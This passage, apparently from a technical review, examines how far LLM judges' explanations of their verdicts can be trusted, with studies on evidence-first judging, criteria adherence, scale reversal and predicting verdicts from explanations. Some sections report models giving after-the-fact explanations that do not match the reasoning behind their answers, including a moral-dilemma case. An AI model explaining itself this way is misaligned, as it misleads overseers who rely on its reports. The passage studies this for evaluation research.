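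The figures probably overstate the problem for the mild reason. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the models the follow-up question in all 30,000 cases, including those where the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. If every admission came from a list that lacked the item, DeepSeek-R1's admission rate for those lists would be about 63% instead of 35% for the mild reason, and about 7% instead of 5% for the absurd one. The absurd reason may be a special case, however, because developers train models not to produce hateful text, which could make a model less likely to repeat the reason.

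Making lists is a different task from judging requirements, but the experiment suggests that an explanation given after a verdict may differ from the reasoning that led to it. An engineer who asks a judge "Why did you reject this?" gets a new explanation, so the original reasoning is better to read where the provider shows it.

### Recording the evidence first

One way to keep a judge from fitting its reasons to a conclusion it already favours is to make it record evidence before it compares anything. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called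 92 ties.

The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional summarising program. The judges saw the pairs without labels, with "true" labels, with false (swapped) labels, and with official-looking labels that carried no information. For the paraphrased pairs, one of the two "true" labels was wrong, because a language model had written both summaries. In a final condition, the judges gave a verdict under the false labels, and the researchers then revealed the true ones.

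Tapwal and colleagues compared three procedures:

- **Direct verdict:** the judge names the better summary and briefly explains why.
- **Criterion-guided reasoning:** the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- **Evidence first:** the judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It may not change these notes later. It then scores both summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the ranking.

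The labels had a large effect on the direct verdicts. Without labels, Gemma 2 chose the first summary 540 times and the second 460 times. With the "true" labels, it chose the one attributed to a language model all 1,000 times. With criterion-guided reasoning, it chose that summary 680 times and the other 105 times, and called the rest ties. With evidence first, it chose that summary 39 times and the other 36 times, and called the remaining 925 ties.

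The next table shows how often the judges changed their verdicts once the researchers revealed the true labels.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criterion-guided | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

The researchers also padded one of the summaries with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone. Let $f$ be the increase in the share of verdicts for the altered summary, $o$ the increase for the other summary and $t$ the increase in ties, counting any decrease as zero. Their measure of anchoring is

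$$\frac{f}{f + o + t}$$

Criterion-guided reasoning was the most easily swayed, scoring 0.90 to 0.97 for both padding and a confident tone. Direct verdicts scored 0.35 to 0.70 and evidence first scored 0.00 to 0.18. These scores make the effect look larger than it was because they give only the direction of the movement. In absolute terms, padding or a confident tone moved 8 to 14 verdicts in 100 under criterion-guided reasoning, 4 to 11 under direct verdicts and at most 2 under evidence first. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency lead a judge to reward an assertive tone. For requirements, the criterion "complete" might lead a judge to reward length in the same way.

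### How far to trust the result

Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If each percentage in the table is based on 1,000 pairs, the sampling error is about two or three points, so a gap between 76% and 22% can't be due to chance. But different documents or prompts could change the figures by much more than the sampling error.

The prompts are a greater concern. The printed prompt for criterion-guided reasoning lists the four criteria, but its output format puts the verdict before the explanation and has no place for notes. If the researchers used it as printed, the judges gave direct verdicts from a prompt that also listed the criteria. This would explain why the first two columns are nearly identical. It would also mean the study can't show that reasoning before the verdict makes a judge easier to sway. The experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, where the model did reason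 first, found that reasoning made the judge harder to sway with padding.

Ties complicate the comparison between direct verdicts and verdicts given after evidence. The printed prompt for direct verdicts allows a tie, but no judge ever gave one, and the appendix describes these judges as forced to pick a side. When a judge has to choose between two equally good texts, almost anything can change its verdict. When the evidence came first, the judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties. A tie was the right answer for most of these pairs, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also never change its verdict.

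To rule this out, the study would have to show that the evidence-first judges detect real differences. Judges in the study nearly always chose language models' summaries over much weaker ones from traditional programs, but the paper doesn't identify which procedure those judges used.

The researchers also didn't include a control in which they asked for a second verdict without revealing anything, so some judges may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The results for false labels don't settle this, because the paper contradicts itself about them. The main text reports that direct verdicts hardly moved towards the false labels, while the appendix describes strong anchoring.

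One set of figures is best ignored. The researchers measured how much an explanation changed when labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same. They represented each explanation as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and defined the drift between two explanations as

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. They report drifts of 0.75 to 0.81, which means cosines of −0.50 to −0.62. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be well above 0, so there is probably an error in either the formula or the figures.

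Even if all the other figures are right, they show only that the verdicts were stable. Tapwal and colleagues describe stability under irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

The judges in this study were also small models that are now old. Newer judges still need some protection against bias, since Lukassen and colleagues found that an irrelevant appeal to authority biased all five of their 2026 judges when it accompanied the better answer. But neither study tested models that recent with the evidence written before the verdict.

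*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a related procedure on essays, summaries and other short texts. The judge works through a fixed checklist and cites evidence for each item, and a program checks the citations against the text where it can. Without the evidence step, GPT-4o mini's agreement with human scores fell on all four datasets, for example from 0.71 to 0.68 on one set of essays, but each drop was within the margin of error. The main reason to include the evidence step is therefore that it gives readers something to check, though it may also make the verdicts slightly more accurate.

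### Evidence first on the stopwatch requirement

The following example applies the procedure to the stopwatch requirement on performance, using invented notes and verdicts. The first prompt contains the requirement, the project description, the definitions of the characteristics and an instruction to write only notes with quotations. A program confirms that the quoted words occur in the documents and saves the notes. The second prompt contains the notes, the definitions and an instruction to give the verdicts, but not the requirement. Ranking does not apply because there is only one requirement.

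| Characteristic | Saved note | Verdict from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | "significant": the sentence sets no threshold, so readers may differ on how much lag is acceptable | No |
| Verifiable | "without significant lag": there is no limit to measure against and no test condition | No |
| Singular | "lag" and "errors": these are two qualities that need separate tests | No |
| Necessary | "efficient and reliable tool" in the project description: a stated goal calls for this | Yes |

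The procedure would make some bad verdicts harder to reach, such as Llama 2's verdict that the requirement to display the elapsed time is not singular. If the first prompt had required a separate quotation for each demand, Llama 2 would have had to find two demands in a sentence that contains one. A program could confirm that there were two quotations, but a person would still have to check that they were separate demands.

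Missing information is harder to handle, because a judge can't quote words that aren't there. The note has to name the gap, such as missing test conditions in the performance requirement, and a program can't easily confirm that the gap exists. Hong and colleagues therefore set different evidence rules for different kinds of checklist item.

Saved notes keep any bias that was present when the judge wrote them. If the first prompt includes the label "draft", the judge may collect more objections, so the label has to be removed from both prompts. Even without the label, a reasoning model might settle on a verdict in its hidden reasoning and then choose quotations to support it.

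The two-step design allows a direct test of whether the notes produced the verdicts. A researcher can delete the note about "lag" and "errors" and run the second prompt again. That prompt doesn't contain the requirement, so the judge has no other evidence of two separate demands. If the judge still answers "not singular", the note was not the reason for the verdict.

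## Whether the verdict follows the stated criteria

When a judge rejects a requirement "under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, because it is ambiguous and not verifiable", it implies that it reached the verdict by applying the standard. If the judge also scores the requirement on each characteristic in the standard, a user can partly check this from the judge's outputs alone, because the scores should account for the verdict. Criteria adherence is the extent to which the scores account for the verdict.

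### Measuring criteria adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced this measure as "schematic adherence". For each text $i$, the judge gives a score $f_{ij}$ on each of $k$ criteria and an overall verdict $o_i$, also as a number. The researchers then look for the weights $\beta$ that best reproduce the verdicts from the scores:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

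The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is the part of the verdict that the scores can't account for. An extended equation adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \sum_{j \le \ell} \gamma_{j\ell}\, f_{ij} f_{i\ell} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\gamma$ stands for the extra weights, and the terms with $j = \ell$ are the squares. The products matter because a judge may not simply add up its scores. It might pass a requirement only if the requirement is both unambiguous and verifiable. For each equation, with $\hat{o}_i$ as the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ as the average verdict,

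$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means that the scores reproduce every verdict, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average each time. Criteria adherence is the larger of the two equations' $R^2$ values. In practice this is the extended equation's value, because that equation includes the linear one as a special case and so can't fit the same data worse.

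In the following invented example, two judges assess eight requirements. They agree on which characteristics each requirement passes (1) or fails (0), but they give different overall scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Requirement | Unambiguous | Verifiable | Singular | Label | Judge A: overall | Judge B: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | draft | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approved | 1 | 3 |
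| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | approved | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | draft | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | approved | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | draft | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | draft | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approved | 5 | 5 |

Judge A gives a 5 only when a requirement is both unambiguous and verifiable. The best linear equation gives two points for each of these characteristics, so it predicts 0, 2 or 4 where Judge A's verdicts are 1, 1 and 5. Each prediction is wrong by one point, and the squared errors sum to 8. The squared distances from the average verdict sum to 24, so $R^2$ is $1 - 8/24 = 0.67$. When the equation includes the product of the two scores, it reproduces every verdict, and Judge A's criteria adherence is 1.

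For Judge B, the best linear equation is two points plus one for each of the same two characteristics. It is also wrong by one point every time, but the verdicts vary less, so $R^2 = 1 - 8/12 = 0.33$. Adding products of the characteristics doesn't improve the fit. The errors arise because Judge B adds two points for the label "approved". If it explained its low score for requirement 6 by saying that the requirement is not verifiable, that would be true but would account for only one point, while the label "draft" lowered the score by two.

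A real test needs far more requirements, because an equation with enough terms can fit any set of verdicts. With nine yes-or-no characteristics, the extended equation has 45 terms besides the constant (squared terms add nothing, since 0 and 1 are their own squares). If it were fitted to the 63 smart home requirements, even random verdicts would give an average $R^2$ of about $45/62 = 0.73$.

### From 0.10 to 0.74

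*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) reports criteria adherence ranging from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Both figures come from the 2025 study, which used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. The judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale.

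| Judge | $R^2$, linear equation | $R^2$, extended equation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

The 0.10 is DeepSeek's worst result, obtained with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it reached 0.29, which is still low. All four judges are now old models.

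Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges fail to apply the criteria as instructed. They may be right, but a low value can have several causes, some of them fairly harmless.

One is noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that repeated judgements changed 13.6% of the time on average at a temperature of 1. If a judge's verdicts split evenly between two options, this rate implies a correlation of $1 - 2 \times 0.136 = 0.73$ between runs, so scores that stay fixed from run to run could account for at most 73% of the variation in verdicts. This much noise could explain much of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall, but not DeepSeek's.

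Formatting probably explains some of DeepSeek's result. Without reasoning, 13% to 17% of its criterion scores were in a form the researchers' program couldn't read, so it recorded them as ties. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was below 0.1%. A false tie on a criterion weakens the link between that criterion and the verdict.

The prompt also told the judge to weight each criterion according to the question. Correctness might decide the verdict on a mathematics question, for example, while style might decide it for a poem. A single equation for all 500 questions cannot account for these adjustments, even though the judge was following its instructions.

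The remaining causes are criteria missing from the list and influences that should not count. Either could explain why DeepQuali gave less than top readiness scores to stories with no listed problem. Researchers can look for these causes by adding candidates to the equation. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits the verdicts of 19 judges to 87 attributes of the assessed answers. On average, the correctness of the final answer counted about four times as much as a typical attribute, and harmfulness, which counted against the answer, nearly six times as much. For requirements, the candidates could include length, formality and approval status. In the invented example, adding the label to the equation raises Judge B's $R^2$ from 0.33 to 1.

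A high value doesn't prove that the criteria decided the verdict either. In the Arena-Hard study, the judges' scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished between supposedly different criteria. A judge that forms a general impression and then scores every criterion to match would have excellent criteria adherence. Judge B would too if it failed every draft on all three characteristics and passed every approved requirement. Its scores would account perfectly for its verdicts, even though the label alone decided both.

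### Reversing the scale

A judge that follows the descriptions of its score levels should give the same assessment whichever way the levels are numbered. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", while keeping the criteria the same. They converted each reversed score $s$ back with $6 - s$ on a five-point scale and compared it with the judge's normal score.

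To subtract the changes that happen anyway, the researchers also ran the normal version twice. If $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of identical scores in the two normal runs and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of identical scores in a normal and a reversed run, the effect of the reversal is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

For example, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores for summaries when the scale stayed the same, but only 80.8% when the scale was reversed, so $\Delta$ is 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 repeated a similar share after the reversal, 81.9%, but it repeated only 86.2% when the scale stayed the same, so the reversal accounted for only about 4 points.

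The reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them.

| Benchmark | Smallest $\Delta$ | Largest $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.027 (Qwen3.5 27B) | 0.249 (GPT-4o mini) |
| BiGGen-Bench (varied tasks) | 0.008 (GPT-5 mini) | 0.242 (GPT-4o mini) |
| MT-Bench (conversations, ten-point scale) | 0.067 (GPT-5 mini) | 0.333 (Gemma 4 31B) |
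| JudgeBench (answers that are right or wrong) | 0.000 (GPT-5.4) | 0.161 (GPT-4o mini) |
| RewardBench (helpfulness and safety) | 0.017 (GPT-5.4) | 0.222 (Gemma 4 31B) |

The judges had to write their reasoning before the score. A judge can therefore describe a text's strengths and weaknesses and then give a score that depends partly on whether high or low numbers mean better quality.

GPT-4o mini was fairly consistent on each scale but gave different assessments on the two. Kim and colleagues found that, on a subset of the summaries, two reversed runs agreed 86.6% of the time and two normal runs 90.2%, but a normal and a reversed run agreed only 65.0% of the time. If the reversed scale only made the judge more erratic, the two reversed runs should also have differed greatly from each other. One objection is that the reversed scale's "1 = excellent" is an unusual convention, and people would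 slip up with it too. The judge could still be misreading that scale in a consistent way, in which case its normal scores might be fine.

For six of the seven judges, the reversal had the least effect on judgements of a summary's consistency with its source, and the most on judgements of either coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that judges apply a criterion more reliably when they can check it against something, but they treat this as a hypothesis because safety, which had fairly explicit rules, was among the most affected criteria on another benchmark. None of the benchmarks contained requirements, but if the hypothesis holds for them, judges should apply "singular" more reliably than "appropriate".

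Averaging the normal and reversed scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. But most of the benefit seems to come from scoring twice. The mixed average did not clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs in any of 20 cases.

Other details of the prompt can also change verdicts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models and found that a more detailed prompt could make judges 28.9 percentage points less lenient when they marked answers as accurate or inaccurate. Two teams that cite the same standard may therefore apply different thresholds if their prompts differ in detail.

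### Recovering the criteria from outside

Criteria adherence only tests criteria that somebody has listed. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, try to discover the criteria from the judge's behaviour. Their method, which IBM Research developed, has two parts. CLoVE explains single verdicts:

1. A separate language model writes reasons for each possible verdict, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and condenses them into short concepts.
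2. A standard technique called LIME removes words from the text at random, observes how the judge's verdict changes, and lists the words that mattered most.
3. A language model checks whether these words support each concept, and CLoVE discards the concepts they don't support.
4. The remaining concepts form an explanation with a "because" part for the verdict and a "despite" part against it.

In one example, a judge wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. According to CLoVE's explanation, the judge did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". The "despite" part suggests how to repair the criterion, here by making an exception for cooking.

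GloVE then combines many such explanations into general rules. It groups similar concepts, and a language model proposes several labels for each group. A program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each label, and the label that covers the most concepts replaces them. After several rounds, GloVE produces rules such as "harmful if the text requests a weapon, despite a video game context". A comparable rule for requirements might be "not verifiable if there is a vague adjective, despite a stated time limit".

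The main measure is fidelity, the share of texts on which the rules give the same verdict as the judge. The evaluation compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that builds rules from single words, on seven datasets and two judges designed to detect harmful content.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE / GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE / GELPE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
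| BeaverTails | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE did better on six datasets and equally well on the seventh. For Llama Guard, it did better on only one and slightly worse on most, although its F1 score was much higher on three. The highest figures are the least informative because they probably come from datasets that consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, where the single rule "always harmful" would do about as well. The lowest figure, 0.57, is not much better than chance.

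Eighteen IBM employees saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted a judge's verdicts on ten prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, which is not a significant difference, though participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules. The study had no group without rules, so it can't show whether either method helped.

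The paper describes the concepts as sufficient to change the verdict, but its verification in step 3 only checks that they match the important words. The word "fish", for example, might affect the judge's verdict for some reason other than the culinary context.

All these tests were on harmful-content detection, not specifications, and the method would probably work less well on some quality characteristics. LIME finds which words influenced a verdict by removing them, so it can't point to missing information, such as the condition that triggers an alarm. But general rules could reveal patterns that are hard to see in explanations of single verdicts. For example, the rule for the judge that found all ten stopwatch requirements not singular would be "always not singular".

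### Letting fixed rules decide

A team can have the language model score each characteristic and use an ordinary program to turn the scores into a verdict by rules that anyone can read, such as "reject the requirement if it fails any characteristic". The team then does not need to work out how the model combines its criteria. The rule that the user reads is the one that produced the verdict, although each score still needs its own explanation.

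*Fuzzy-Based Assessment of Stakeholder Feedback in Software Requirements* (Trinkūnas and Miliauskaitė, 2025; accepted by a journal in May 2026) presents such a system. It assesses requirements revised at a stakeholder's request, not whole specifications. A trained classifier scores five defects from 0 to 1: subjective, ambiguous, non-verifiable, negative and vague wording. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, scores whether the revision makes the requested change and whether it preserves the rest of the requirement.

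The seven scores are then combined by fuzzy rules, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. For example, an ambiguity score of 0.4 counts as "average" to a degree of 0.33 and as "low" to a degree of 0.22, so a small change in the score never causes a sudden jump in the result. Twelve rules combine the defects into a severity, seven combine the two scores from the language model into a correctness, and nine combine severity and correctness into a final quality. A single table of rules with three levels for each of the seven inputs would need $3^7 = 2{,}187$ entries, too many for anyone to read. The 28 rules in three stages let a user see whether a poor result comes from bad wording or from a badly implemented change.

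The user can't see why the ambiguity score was 0.4. On new requirements, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.66 and got all five labels right 63% of the time. Its training data included only four different requirements with the "negative" defect. The language model's output format allows only numbers, so it gives no reasons for its two scores. If it wrongly scores a change as missing, the rules will turn that mistake into a low quality rating.

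Showing the arithmetic lets readers catch some errors, including one in this paper. Ten people and several language model set-ups revised the same 20 requirements, and the paper reports totals of 169.63 for people and 172.25 for the models, out of 200. It defines the total as ten times the sum of the final quality ratings. Those ratings add up to 13.18 for people and 13.00 for the models, so the totals should be 131.8 and 130.0, which puts people slightly ahead. The published totals instead add up all ten rows of the results table, including inputs and intermediate results. The difference between people and models is tiny either way, and the ratings come from the system itself, so they don't show whether its measure of quality is right.

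Somebody also has to choose the rules. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) finds that weighting criteria by importance can improve agreement with preferred answers by up to 5.79% over equal weights. Any weighted average may be a bad idea for requirements, since eight good scores don't make up for a requirement that nobody can build. A fixed rule also can't adapt to context as a judge can, for example by tolerating vague wording in an early draft. The team would have to write a separate rule for drafts, though everyone could then see it.

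The scores themselves are often debatable. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on individual criteria for research reports 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). If two judges agreed at that rate, independently, on each of the nine characteristics of a requirement, they would agree on all nine for only $0.785^9$, or 11%, of requirements. The real figure would probably be higher, because disagreements tend to cluster on difficult texts. But if a requirement is rejected for a single failure, one disputed score can reverse the verdict.

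A team that uses fixed rules should at least have the judge score each characteristic in a separate prompt, as Lubos and colleagues did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does the same to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. The team can also ask the judge to support each score with a quotation, as in the evidence-first procedure.

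## Whether the explanation predicts the model's other verdicts

Users can also test an explanation by using it to predict the model's other verdicts. If a model rejects "The app shall respond quickly" because "quickly" sets no measurable limit, users would expect it to accept the sentence once a limit is added. When such predictions are correct, the explanation is useful even if nobody can see inside the model.

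### Measuring predictive value

The predictive value of an explanation is how much it improves an observer's predictions of the model's verdicts on altered versions of the text. If $A_{\text{with}}$ is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and $A_{\text{without}}$ the share without it, then

$$\text{predictive value} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} \qquad \text{normalised} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

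*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the normalised version, which is the share of the possible improvement in an observer's predictions that the explanation delivers. Subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation matters because an observer can often predict a verdict simply by assuming that it will stay the same.

In this invented example, three judges fail the original sentence as not verifiable, and all explain that "quickly" sets no measurable limit. Only one, the limit judge, applies that reason. The number judge passes any sentence that contains a number, and the constant judge fails everything.

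| Version | Limit judge | Number judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "The app shall respond quickly." | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Limit added: "The app shall respond within 100 milliseconds." | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Reworded: "The app shall give a rapid response." | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Irrelevant number: "The app shall respond quickly on all 12 screens." | Fail | Pass | Fail |

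A reader without the explanation might expect a "fail" for all three altered versions, while a reader who believes the explanation expects a "pass" only for the version with the limit. For the limit judge, the explanation raises the reader's score from 2 out of 3 to 3, so its normalised value is 1. For the number judge, the score rises from 1 to 2, so the normalised value is 0.5. For the constant judge, the score falls from 3 to 2 because the explanation is misleading.

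The result depends heavily on which altered texts are used. The number judge's explanation would look perfect if the test left out the text with the irrelevant number, and the test could not distinguish the constant judge from the limit judge without the text with the added limit. Chen and colleagues therefore report results for relevant and irrelevant edits separately, because a simple average would give the same score to a judge that never changes its verdict and one that changes it after every edit.

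### Eighteen models and 7,000 altered cases

Cue tests can only detect explanations that fail, and they detect fewer as newer models learn to ignore the cues. Mayne and colleagues wanted a measure that could also show when explanations succeed, and their results are the strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations of their own answers.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer generations have since replaced. The models answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. The questions were based on seven datasets, about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas in traffic. One question describes a man in his forties with normal cholesterol and blood pressure, among other details, and asks whether he has heart disease.

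For the altered cases, the researchers mostly searched the same dataset for real cases that differed from the original in one or two details, such as the patient's age. They avoided random changes and edits written by a language model because these often produce cases that make no sense. They also avoided distant cases, because predicting the model's answers to those can require information that the explanation doesn't contain. For example, suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. An observer can't use this explanation to predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

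Five language models acted as observers and predicted the answers to 7,000 altered cases, with and without the explanations. Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. At the upper end, this is roughly a rise from 70% to 80%, so one prediction in five is still wrong.

Some of those errors are unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be fully predicted. For Qwen3 32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve 78% of the possible improvement. The explanations achieved 36%, so most of the shortfall has causes other than this inconsistency.

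The gain also varied by subject, from 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes to 6% on the moral dilemmas. If requirements follow the same pattern, explanations about "verifiable", which has a fairly definite test, should predict a judge's verdicts better than explanations about "appropriate".

These are averages, and some explanations misled the observers. For the ten models with published figures, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation in 6% to 15% of cases. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the larger ones were mostly between 6% and 8%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

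### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might help an observer only because it lists sensible considerations, which any competent model could do. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each kind of explanation produced.

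| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than those from other models, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. But the other models' explanations helped 88% to 95% as much, so an observer mostly learns how a reasonable model would arrive at the answer, and only a little that is specific to the model that gave it.

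The source of an explanation may not matter much to a user of a requirements judge. If most competent judges fail a sentence because it lacks a measurable limit, an explanation that gives that reason will predict this judge's verdicts well, whichever model wrote it. The source matters when the judge has an unusual tendency, such as failing every requirement as not singular. Another model's explanation would not reveal that tendency, and the judge's own might not either.

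### People gained less than models

All the observers in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) reported a test with 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no general-knowledge question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered question. They then predicted again after also seeing GPT-4's explanation.

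Their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Part of that rise may have come from the fact that they were considering the same question a second time.

The results also depended on how the researchers had altered the question. Each row of the table covers 100 questions.

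| Alteration | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a similar one | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Quantity word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

The explanations helped slightly with the controlled edits and hardly at all with questions that a language model had written freely, so a test of requirements should probably use small, deliberate edits.

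The participants' comments suggest why the gain was small. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that they could apply directly to the new question. Other explanations omitted the detail that had changed or drew attention to the wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

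Writing explanations more fluently would probably not make them better at predicting the model's other verdicts. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting the most important evidence as fluent text improved a model's predictions very little, while presenting the most relevant sentence helped much more. If a requirement uses the word "quickly" without a time limit, quoting the word and naming the missing limit may help more than a polished paragraph.

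Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers. The weaker one gained about 30 points and the stronger about 15, both far more than the people did. The models seem to have had the option of not guessing, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On questions that people also answered, model predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, where coin flips would match 50%. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in this kind of test, and the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may be larger than a human reader's would be.

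Another problem is that a model can often predict another model's answer from its own knowledge of the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a model that saw only the task description and the possible labels scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A high score with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation helped, but subtracting the accuracy without an explanation corrects for this.

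### Explanations of surprising behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a model did something unexpected in an ordinary conversation. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A good explanation of the mistake would let an observer predict this drop.

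The researchers gave observers the conversation, with or without the model's explanation, and asked whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. Explanations by two Qwen models did not help any of the five observers predict this, and the observers ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

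In the same paper, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change behaviour, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This casts some doubt on models' self-knowledge, but it doesn't directly contradict the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because predicting the effects of edits is a different task from writing explanations.

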